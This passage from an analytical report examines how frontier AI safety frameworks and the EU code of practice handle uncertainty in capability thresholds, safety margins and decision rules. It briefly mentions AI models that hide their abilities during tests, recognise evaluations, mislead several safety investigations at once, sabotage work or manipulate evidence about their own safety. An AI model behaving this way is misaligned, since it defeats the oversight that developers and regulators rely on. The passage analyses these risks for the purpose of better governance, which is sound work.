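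When the threshold is near an end of the interval, the verdict depends on details of the method. At a threshold of 0.77, the verdict on the agent is undecided. If the analyst assumed that the two checks were independent, the interval would start at 0.773 and the agent would pass, but this would be a mistake because the errors are correlated. The agent would also pass with a one-sided 95% limit, which is about 0.775, but only because that rule allows a 5% chance of a wrong pass instead of 2.5%.

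The certificate also records how the team produced the interval and gives a deadline for repeating the measurement, 90 days after issue. A deadline makes sense for AI systems because a score can become outdated when the model, its tools or its users change.

Laboratories sometimes add two verdicts to "pass" and "fail". *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, calls a result a "conditional pass" if it is on the right side of the limit but inside the guard band, and a "conditional fail" if it is just on the wrong side. With a guard band of two standard errors, the agent's 0.808 would be a conditional pass at a threshold of 0.80. That label seems too favorable for a result with a 35% chance of falling short, and "undecided" describes it better.

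ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement, because the same result can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. This matters even more when a company tests its own model, since the company could otherwise see the score and then choose a rule that the model passes.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

The right size for a margin depends on the cost of each mistake. A false alarm means treating a model as over the limit when it isn't, and a miss means treating it as within the limit when it is over. Let p be the chance that the model is over the limit. "Acting" means doing whatever the limit calls for, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release. The expected costs are:

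expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false alarm

expected cost of not acting = p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when the second cost is larger than the first, which happens when:

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance that the model is over the limit is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If errors are normally distributed, this means acting unless the model's estimated score is at least 2.33 standard errors on the safe side of the limit. The table gives the margins for other ratios.

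| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance of being over the limit is above | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 43 | 2.3% | 2 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 |

Simple acceptance minimizes expected harm only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, which is hard to believe of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The table can also be used to infer how a company weighs the two mistakes from its decision to release a model. A company that releases a model with a 10% chance of being over the limit is acting as if a miss is at most nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

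The formula assumes that every miss is equally bad. If the harm grows with the distance beyond the limit, the developer should average the harm over all possible true values, and very high values may account for most of that average. The margins also become unreliable when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. At a ratio of a million to one, the margin would be 4.75 standard errors, and a systematic error could easily be larger than that.

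Whoever sets the cost ratio also strongly influences the result. A false alarm costs the developer revenue, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses will choose a margin that is too small for the public. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to AI companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, based on the risks people accept in everyday life.

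### The price of a margin

Margins make safe models fail more often. Suppose the minimum safe score is 0.75, a model's true score is 0.80, and the standard error is 0.04. Without a margin, the model passes 89% of the time. With a margin of 2.33 standard errors, the pass mark is 0.843 and the model passes only 14% of the time. Increasing the number of test items from 100 to 1,600 reduces the standard error to 0.01 and the pass mark to 0.773, and the model then passes more than 99% of the time. The extra testing costs money and may delay the release. A model with a true score of 0.76, closer to the minimum, would need about 24,000 items to have a 90% chance of passing.

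A margin on the other side of the limit protects against false alarms instead. In an example from JCGM, a police radar has a standard error of 2%. The police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, so they should issue tickets only for measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more.

The same rule would reward AI companies for imprecise measurements. Suppose a company has to act only if its results clearly show that a model is above 60% on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the model scores 70%. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%, so the company has to act. With 20 items, the interval runs from about 50% to 90%, so it doesn't. A speeding driver can't exploit the rule because the police choose the radar, but AI companies often design their own tests. If the company instead has to show that the whole interval is below 60%, a small test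 makes passing harder. An "undecided" verdict can encourage small tests if the release goes ahead in the meantime, or large ones if it has to wait.

Regulators in other fields have found ways to remove the reward for imprecision. JCGM describes a rule for measuring instruments that uses simple acceptance but requires two standard errors to be at most a third of the largest error that the specification permits. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency bases its guard band on the largest standard uncertainty it accepts from any laboratory, so a less precise laboratory doesn't get a wider one. An AI regulator could likewise set a maximum standard error for each test. That would prevent companies from using tests that are too small, but it would do nothing about the elicitation gap.

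### How aviation sets its limits and checks them

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure of each type per billion flight hours came from accident records. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), traces it to British work on Concorde. The British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. This gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all such failures together. The regulator then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and divided the allowance equally among them, as in a Bonferroni correction, to get one per billion hours.

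Nobody can check this limit from flight hours alone. By the rule of three, checking it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 60 years if aircraft fly 50 million hours a year. Manufacturers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components, using service records where they exist. The FAA also requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers must also look for causes that could make several components fail together, and meeting the numerical limit isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

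The numerical rule has some leeway on the unsafe side because component data are imprecise. A calculated probability up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. The FAA also wants manufacturers to treat uncertainty conservatively. If they can't validate important data, as with a new type of system, they should add conservatism or show that the conclusion doesn't depend on those data. They can relax some of the precautions later if service data support it. The threefold leeway is defensible because the design rules provide separate protection and decades of flying have shown that the resulting safety is acceptable.

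Another way to allow for uncertainty is to set two limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an example from the UK nuclear industry, in which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If an estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, its range extends to both limits but crosses neither, so the uncertainty doesn't change how the risk is classified.

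### Limits without a failure record

Levy and Perl (2026) propose a similar system for AI in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions it covers. The developer would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if the bound was below the limit. The authority would make the value judgment instead of the developer. A less precise test would raise the bound, making it harder to pass.

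The proposal suits narrow systems, such as the automatic braking system in Levy and Perl's demonstration. Testers can define a failure of the brakes and sample the conditions in which it might occur. But the method treats failures as random events, so it doesn't cover deliberate attacks, such as someone searching for a way to misuse a model. It also assumes that the model's confidence in its leading wrong answer follows a bell curve, at least after a mathematical transformation, and this isn't true of every system.

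Frontier AI has no equivalent of the service records that aircraft manufacturers use. A new model has no history of its own, and its predecessors' records may not apply to its new abilities. No one can be sure of listing all the ways it could cause a catastrophe, either. The British regulator needed such a list, or at least a rough one, to divide its allowance by 100. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts this with medicine, where doctors can identify liver damage from a drug with laboratory tests or scans, record it, and combine many cases to estimate how often it happens.

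Many AI developers avoid needing an absolute limit by judging marginal risk, the increase in risk over a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every increase looks small, but the last model has 2.6 times the original risk.

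AI developers could follow the aviation practice for new systems, starting with wide margins and relaxing them as evidence comes in. For catastrophic risks, however, that evidence would build very slowly. Even if releases were independent and equally risky, a hundred without a catastrophe would show only that the risk per release is below about 3%.

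## What company safety frameworks say about uncertain thresholds

To apply a margin, a developer needs a numerical limit, an estimate of the error and a rule for close results. Few frontier AI companies provide all three in their safety frameworks. Most describe capability thresholds in words, and senior staff weigh the evidence and decide whether a model has reached one.

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. The fifth, version 3.4, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. OpenAI uses two documents, from April 2025 and May 2026. The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks discussed here date from 2025, and later revisions may differ.

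### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with developing novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Three of them depend on words such as "significantly" and "plausible". Footnotes narrow some of the terms. For novel weapons, the team using the model might have millions of dollars, the specialists it would otherwise need might number in the hundreds, and the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19. But no test directly measures whether a model can "functionally substitute" for such a specialist, so someone has to judge how test scores relate to the threshold.

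The misalignment threshold applies once it is plausible, even if unproven, that AI systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. This wording builds in some caution because doubt triggers the threshold earlier, but the size of the safety margin depends on what "plausible" means. If it means a 5% chance, and errors follow a bell curve, the threshold applies once a model's estimated ability is within 1.64 standard errors of the dangerous level. If it means 40%, the margin is only 0.25 standard errors.

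Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe at each level, and admits that companies may disagree about what counts as strong. It would prefer third parties, such as national regulators, to judge the arguments. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them if its competitors don't.

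### A factor of five and a doubled rate of progress

The automated-research threshold includes quantities that a company could try to measure. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

Suppose Anthropic's models could do all of its staff's work, but at an estimated eight times the cost. If the 90% interval runs from a third of that estimate to three times it, there is about a 24% chance that the true cost ratio is five or less. The policy has no rule for whether a 24% chance is enough.

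To meet the test for acceleration, overall AI capabilities must improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain in "effective" scale. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9²).

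Because doubling the rate squares the yearly gain, the result is sensitive to the baseline. Suppose the company measures an 81-fold gain but isn't sure whether a normal year brings a gain of seven or twelve times. The ratio of the rates is the ratio of the logarithms:

ln 81 / ln 7 = 2.26

ln 81 / ln 12 = 1.77

The same year of progress is over the threshold with one baseline and under it with the other.

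Even if the company has a good measure of capabilities, it still has to estimate two rates from a small number of models. If the standard error is 10% for the old rate and 20% for the new one, and the errors are independent, the ratio has a standard error of about 22%. An estimated ratio of 1.8 would leave roughly a 31% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. For that chance to be 5% or less, the estimate would have to be about 1.46 or lower.

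Comparing the new rate with the fastest earlier one adds a bias, because the period that looks fastest is often one whose rate was overestimated. If four earlier periods had the same true rate, each measured with a standard error of 10%, the fastest would look about 10% too fast on average. A true doubling would then appear as a ratio of about 1.8. Requiring at least three model generations should reduce this bias but can't remove it. The bias makes the threshold harder to reach, and therefore less cautious.

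The policy requires less evidence about causes. Once the rate has doubled, automation only has to be a plausible explanation for much of the increase. Anthropic can also count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which the company relied on this provision to declare the threshold met.

The definition has changed twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. If progress rises with the square root of productivity, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only 41%.

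The July revision dealt with another ambiguity. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools double it, so the overall rate stays the same. Under version 3.4, this doubling doesn't count toward the threshold. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep slowing progress, the trend may continue without accelerating. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A standard error for the rate of progress would not include this uncertainty about what the threshold means.

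### From separate claims to an overall assessment

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and whether the company has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also give an overall risk assessment, but the policy prescribes no calculation for it. The company must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks. There is therefore no fixed ceiling on total risk, since a larger expected benefit could justify a larger risk.

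The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. Outside review is required when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions would keep readers from judging the overall risk. The trust can request a review at any time. Reviewers comment on the quality of the reasoning, but the policy doesn't require them or the company to give a probability or an interval.

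The August 2026 report gives an example of how verbal ratings combine. Anthropic rates unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior as "very unlikely" and supports this with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make it "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

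Whether four weaker ratings add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 25%, and each rating starts from even odds. The odds of misalignment are then 1 to 9 on two lines of evidence and 1 to 3 on the other two. If all four are independent, the odds multiply:

1/9 × 1/9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/729

That is a probability of about 0.14%. If all four lines depend on the same observations, the combined probability may be no lower than 10%, the figure from the strongest line alone. The true value is probably in between, because a model that hides its aims well could mislead several kinds of investigation at once. The report's limitations section covers related concerns, including models that recognize tests more often than the company believes, but the ratings don't show how much the company allowed for them.

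### The sixfold buffer and what replaced it

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a numerical buffer. Its tests were supposed to raise an alarm before a model came within a factor of six, in effective computing power, of a dangerous level. The company planned to repeat the tests after each fourfold increase in effective computing power, which left a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) for errors in predicting how ability grows with scale.

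Anthropic couldn't show that its tests met this standard. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that no available technique could predict the buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the resulting risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

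The second version of the policy, released the same month, replaced the buffer with an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It also dropped a rule to use 1% of computing power for elicitation. Instead, testers had to match the effort expected from potential adversaries and make informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results. Anthropic said it no longer fixed the tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

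A number that nobody can measure gives false assurance, so dropping it was reasonable. But one practical advantage of the old rule was that the company could tell when it had broken it and say so publicly. A breach of "sufficiently far" is much harder to identify.

A buffer in computing power also runs out sooner as progress accelerates. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At the doubled rate, it lasts about five, which is less than the longest allowed gap between two Risk Reports.

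Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the policy's threshold for automated research, and wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore decided to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, since an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missed danger.

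Version 3.0 replaced most of these arrangements two weeks later. The current policy has no fixed buffer, and Anthropic only suggests that it may be worth adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research. Some of the policy's procedures serve a similar purpose to a buffer. For example, if the company finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

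The research organization GovAI had mixed views on the rewrite. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's researchers welcome the extra transparency but point out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

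### OpenAI's margins and its treatment of doubt

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how it complies with laws on frontier AI. When it published the document in May, the company said its older internal standard, the Preparedness Framework, was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise this framework. It was already applying its strictest security controls to one model, Astra, because Astra "may" have reached Critical.

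The newer document attaches numbers to the severity of harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability. The definition therefore covers a 1% chance of a loss just over $1 billion, which has an expected cost of about $10 million, as well as a 0.01% chance of the same loss, which has an expected cost of about $100,000.

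For each of those three risks, the framework describes three tiers of capability in words. In cybersecurity, for example, the top tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. For manipulation, OpenAI has no developed tiers and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

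The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic similarly measures help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline avoids the problem of it moving with each release.

OpenAI deals with the elicitation gap more directly than with other errors. It treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may reveal more, and this corrects in the right direction. OpenAI also calls for "appropriate safety margins" in its framework but doesn't specify their size or how to calculate them, so a margin of either one or twenty percentage points would fit the text.

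OpenAI decides in two stages whether a model has reached a threshold. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations with predetermined performance levels that indicate the model may have reached it. A low score on some of them can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as attacks by expert testers and outside evaluations, and makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

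The framework doesn't specify how many of the automated evaluations have to give a low result. Suppose there are five, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is over the threshold. The chance of a mistake could be as high as 25% if one low result is enough to clear the model, but it is at most 5% if all five must be low. Judgment in the second stage could correct a poor rule in the first, but only if a low result doesn't end the investigation.

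OpenAI also says that, "out of an abundance of caution", it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This amounts to a large safety margin, because the company has to show that a model is below the threshold. But OpenAI describes this as past practice and doesn't promise to do it every time. It also doesn't say how confident it must be to rule a threshold out.

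When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A change in circumstances triggers a new review.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has a more explicit early-warning system. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs evaluations with an alert threshold below each level. An alert means that a model might reach the level before the next round of tests, and it leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. In the framework's first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

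An alert threshold set below the critical level creates a guard band between the two. A model below the alert threshold needs no further action, one inside the band gets more scrutiny, and one above the critical level needs safeguards. This is cautious if the band is wide enough to cover both measurement error and the progress expected before the next test, but the framework does not specify its width.

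Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from harmful outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and Meta would then stop development. A model that gives significant help without enabling the whole scenario is at the high level, and Meta would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk. The high level therefore gives some warning before a model reaches the critical one.

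The word "uniquely" makes the verdict depend on what else is available. If another company has already released a model with the same ability, Meta's model no longer provides anything unique, although the world isn't any safer. Fixed baselines, such as the 2021 tools OpenAI compares against, avoid this problem.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 has the most concrete numbers. One criterion for deployment is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. Another is a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models make statements that contradict their own beliefs.

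xAI's limits are easy to check but don't come with a rule for sampling error. If testers send 100 restricted queries and the model answers four, the measured rate of 4% meets the 5% limit, but the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 9%. Testers could show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% only if the model answered at most one of the 100. The larger problem is that the limits may not correspond to an acceptable risk. A model that lies in 49% of the test cases would meet the MASK criterion, however precisely xAI measured the rate.

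### Why developers avoid numerical risk limits

The Frontier Model Forum argues for capability thresholds mainly on the grounds that capabilities are easier to measure than risks. This argument is strong for a threshold such as xAI's one in 20, which is a test score, but weaker for most of the thresholds in these frameworks. Nobody can tell from a test score alone whether a model substitutes for a world-leading specialist, and experts who try to judge this must consider many of the same questions as experts who estimate a probability of harm.

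The forum also points to AI's lack of an accident record, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on a single estimated probability. When estimates can be off by a factor of ten or more, a model's actual risk could easily be on either side of a one-in-a-million limit. But a company can publish an uncertain estimate without making it the deciding factor, as SaferAI does with its risk models for cyberattacks.

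Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would define how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. The risk estimate would still be uncertain, but the company would have to explain why it set a threshold at one level rather than another. None of the frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI includes an explanation of how its capability thresholds were derived from an acceptable level of risk.

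Anthropic's argument against fixing tests in advance is persuasive, since a hard test may become useless within months. But the argument doesn't apply to the decision rule. A company could let its evaluators choose new tests for each model and still commit beforehand to what chance of a miss it will accept, how much it will allow for elicitation and how it will treat an undecided result. OpenAI does some of this by setting performance levels in advance for its automated evaluations, but not for the holistic judgment that follows.

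### Outside assessments of the frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

Nearly all the companies lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, a numerical limit on how much risk they would accept. They also generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%.

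SaferAI's results are also composite scores, and they depend on its choice of criteria. The organization builds quantitative risk models and believes companies should use them, so a company that deliberately avoids numerical limits will score badly. The finding that risk tolerances are missing is more reliable than the exact percentages, because anyone can check whether a framework includes a risk tolerance. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which removed some commitments and added the Risk Reports.

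In the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, no company's safety framework earned more than a B-. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers for the December 2025 edition, wanted proof that companies could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He complained that they admitted to risks as high as one in three and could neither justify nor improve those figures.

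Russell's comparison shows how far the companies are from the standards of other industries, but nobody could prove such a low risk from experience. By the rule of three, doing so would take about 300 million years without a loss of control. A developer would instead have to derive the figure from an argument about how the system works. When nuclear engineers tried this in 1975, their error bars were much too narrow.

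Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, argued in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They also doubted that evaluations could reliably forecast the abilities of future models or assess the risks from autonomous ones. If they are right, a company that releases a model because it scored below a threshold is more confident than its evidence allows.

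OpenAI also treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, but its framework still allows some evaluations to help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. This can be reasonable when the model fails much easier tasks than the dangerous one, as early models did. A model that can't complete a basic laboratory protocol with good tools and many attempts probably can't design a novel pathogen. The argument becomes weaker as models approach the threshold, and by February 2026 Anthropic was reporting this difficulty with automated research.

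### Caution, judgment and silence

Anthropic and OpenAI respond to some kinds of uncertainty with stricter treatment, leave other kinds to the judgment of their staff, and don't mention several others. The table sorts the main kinds by how the two companies' current documents treat them.

| Source of uncertainty | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests may miss abilities | Judgment | Caution: results are a lower bound |
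| Unclear whether a model is over a threshold | Caution for misalignment, judgment for the rest | Caution in past cases, but no fixed rule |
| Progress after the assessment | Caution for automated research, where expected progress counts | Judgment, with a record of when the reasons may lapse |
| How to combine several results | Judgment | Judgment, after preset test levels |
| Random error in test scores | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
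| Errors with a common cause | One cause mentioned: AI systems that manipulate evidence | Not mentioned |

Random error is the easiest of these to fix, because evaluators already know how to calculate it. A framework could require a confidence limit for every score that supports a verdict, which would take very little extra work. Errors with a common cause are harder to deal with and probably matter more. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety. Such manipulation would be a serious common cause of error, but the recommendation applies only once AI reaches that threshold.

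Uncertainty can also weaken a commitment. Anthropic promises that if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument for safety. If Anthropic is only 70% sure that it is ahead, the promise may not apply, though the company could still choose to pause. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is ahead. Uncertainty has the opposite effect for misalignment, where a plausible danger is enough to call for stronger safeguards.

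## What the EU code and US state laws require

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company documents. California now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice that commits them to having one. Of the three, only the EU code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, and it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

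The EU's AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers these risks. The experts who led the drafting call the code voluntary and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

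### Risk estimates in words or numbers

Measure 3.4 of the code requires a provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market) to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate can be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate form, in words or numbers. The code's examples include a one-word rating such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a pair of numerical ranges. Anthropic's rating of "low rather than very low" would probably be in an acceptable format.

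A numerical range is more informative, but it can still leave the expected damage very uncertain. If a provider puts the probability at 1–5% and the damage at €100 million to €1 billion, the expected damage could be anywhere from €1 million to €50 million. The code doesn't require providers to state how confident they are that the true values lie inside the ranges, and its example doesn't specify the period the probability covers.

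Providers have less freedom over how they estimate risk than over how they present the estimate. They must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. A provider that publishes a one-word estimate should therefore be able to show serious work behind it. It is unclear whether that work must include simulations like SaferAI's, especially since the SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on its exact totals.

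### Measurable tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, the provider divides each risk into tiers based on what a model can do, and may also base them on estimates of the risk itself. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain the uncertainties.

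The code doesn't define "measurable". If the word doesn't include expert judgment, some existing company thresholds, such as Anthropic's on replacing specialists, don't qualify. The code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has no developed tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

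When the provider compares a model with its tiers, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin has to take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

| Uncertainty about | Examples in the code |
|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | The model's capabilities improve after the assessment |
| The risk assessment | Tests don't bring out the model's full ability; similar assessments were inaccurate in the past |
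| The effectiveness of mitigations | Someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts a safeguard |

A standard error leaves out most of these errors, but a provider could get data on some of them by checking how accurate its past assessments were. Suppose its last six pre-release scores on a test were 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 15 points below what outsiders later achieved with the same models. An allowance equal to the average gap, 7 points, would have been too small twice. Even an allowance of 15 points leaves a one in seven chance that the next gap will be larger, assuming the next model is like the previous six.

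The code doesn't specify the size of the margin or a confidence level. In an earlier example, a model had to score below about 35% to stay under a 50% limit, after allowing for elicitation and for sampling error at 99% confidence. A provider that allowed only for sampling error, at 95% confidence, would require a score below about 47%. A model that scored 42% would fail under the first margin and pass under the second, and a provider using either could argue that its margin was appropriate.

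The code also does not explain how to combine the three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the 90% interval for each extends to three times the estimated risk. The combined interval extends to about 6.7 times the estimate if the errors are independent, and to 27 times if they are perfectly correlated. Some correlation is likely, because a model that can hide its abilities during tests may also be good at getting around safeguards.

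### The overall systemic risk

Under the EU code, a provider must determine that each systemic risk is acceptable and that the "overall systemic risk" is too. The provider must explain in its framework how its risk tiers ensure both, but the code provides no formula for combining the separate risks.

If each of the four compulsory risks had a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the union bound would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at no more than 4%. A provider that rated the risks in words can't do this calculation. Four "moderate" risks might add up to a moderate overall risk or a high one, and a single flaw, such as a technique that defeats all the model's refusals, could raise several of them together. Separate limits don't determine the total, so the easiest approach, calling the overall risk acceptable whenever each separate risk is, would make the second duty pointless.

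The overall judgment also seems to cover only the model under assessment, including its versions. If so, it would leave out risk that builds up across successive models or competing companies.

Under the EU code, a provider may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, and it must add safeguards and reassess the risks. The code doesn't require a stricter standard for reassessments, although each one is another chance for an unsafe model to pass by luck.

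### The justification for the AI Office

The provider explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim version must still contain this justification.

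The requirement to describe the margin is the code's strongest rule on uncertainty, because it means providers must have one. The public may never see the details, since providers publish only a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office therefore has to judge for itself whether a margin is wide enough.

Providers normally have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. An allowance for later capability improvements therefore has to cover about six months, unless the provider changes the model or learns something that undermines its justification sooner.

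Measure 7.3 also requires the provider to report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, which makes it harder to select the favorable ones. For each relevant evaluation, the provider includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show how a test works, but they are too few to check its accuracy. Even if the AI Office found no grading mistakes in them, the true error rate could still be as high as 45%.

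### Standards for evaluations

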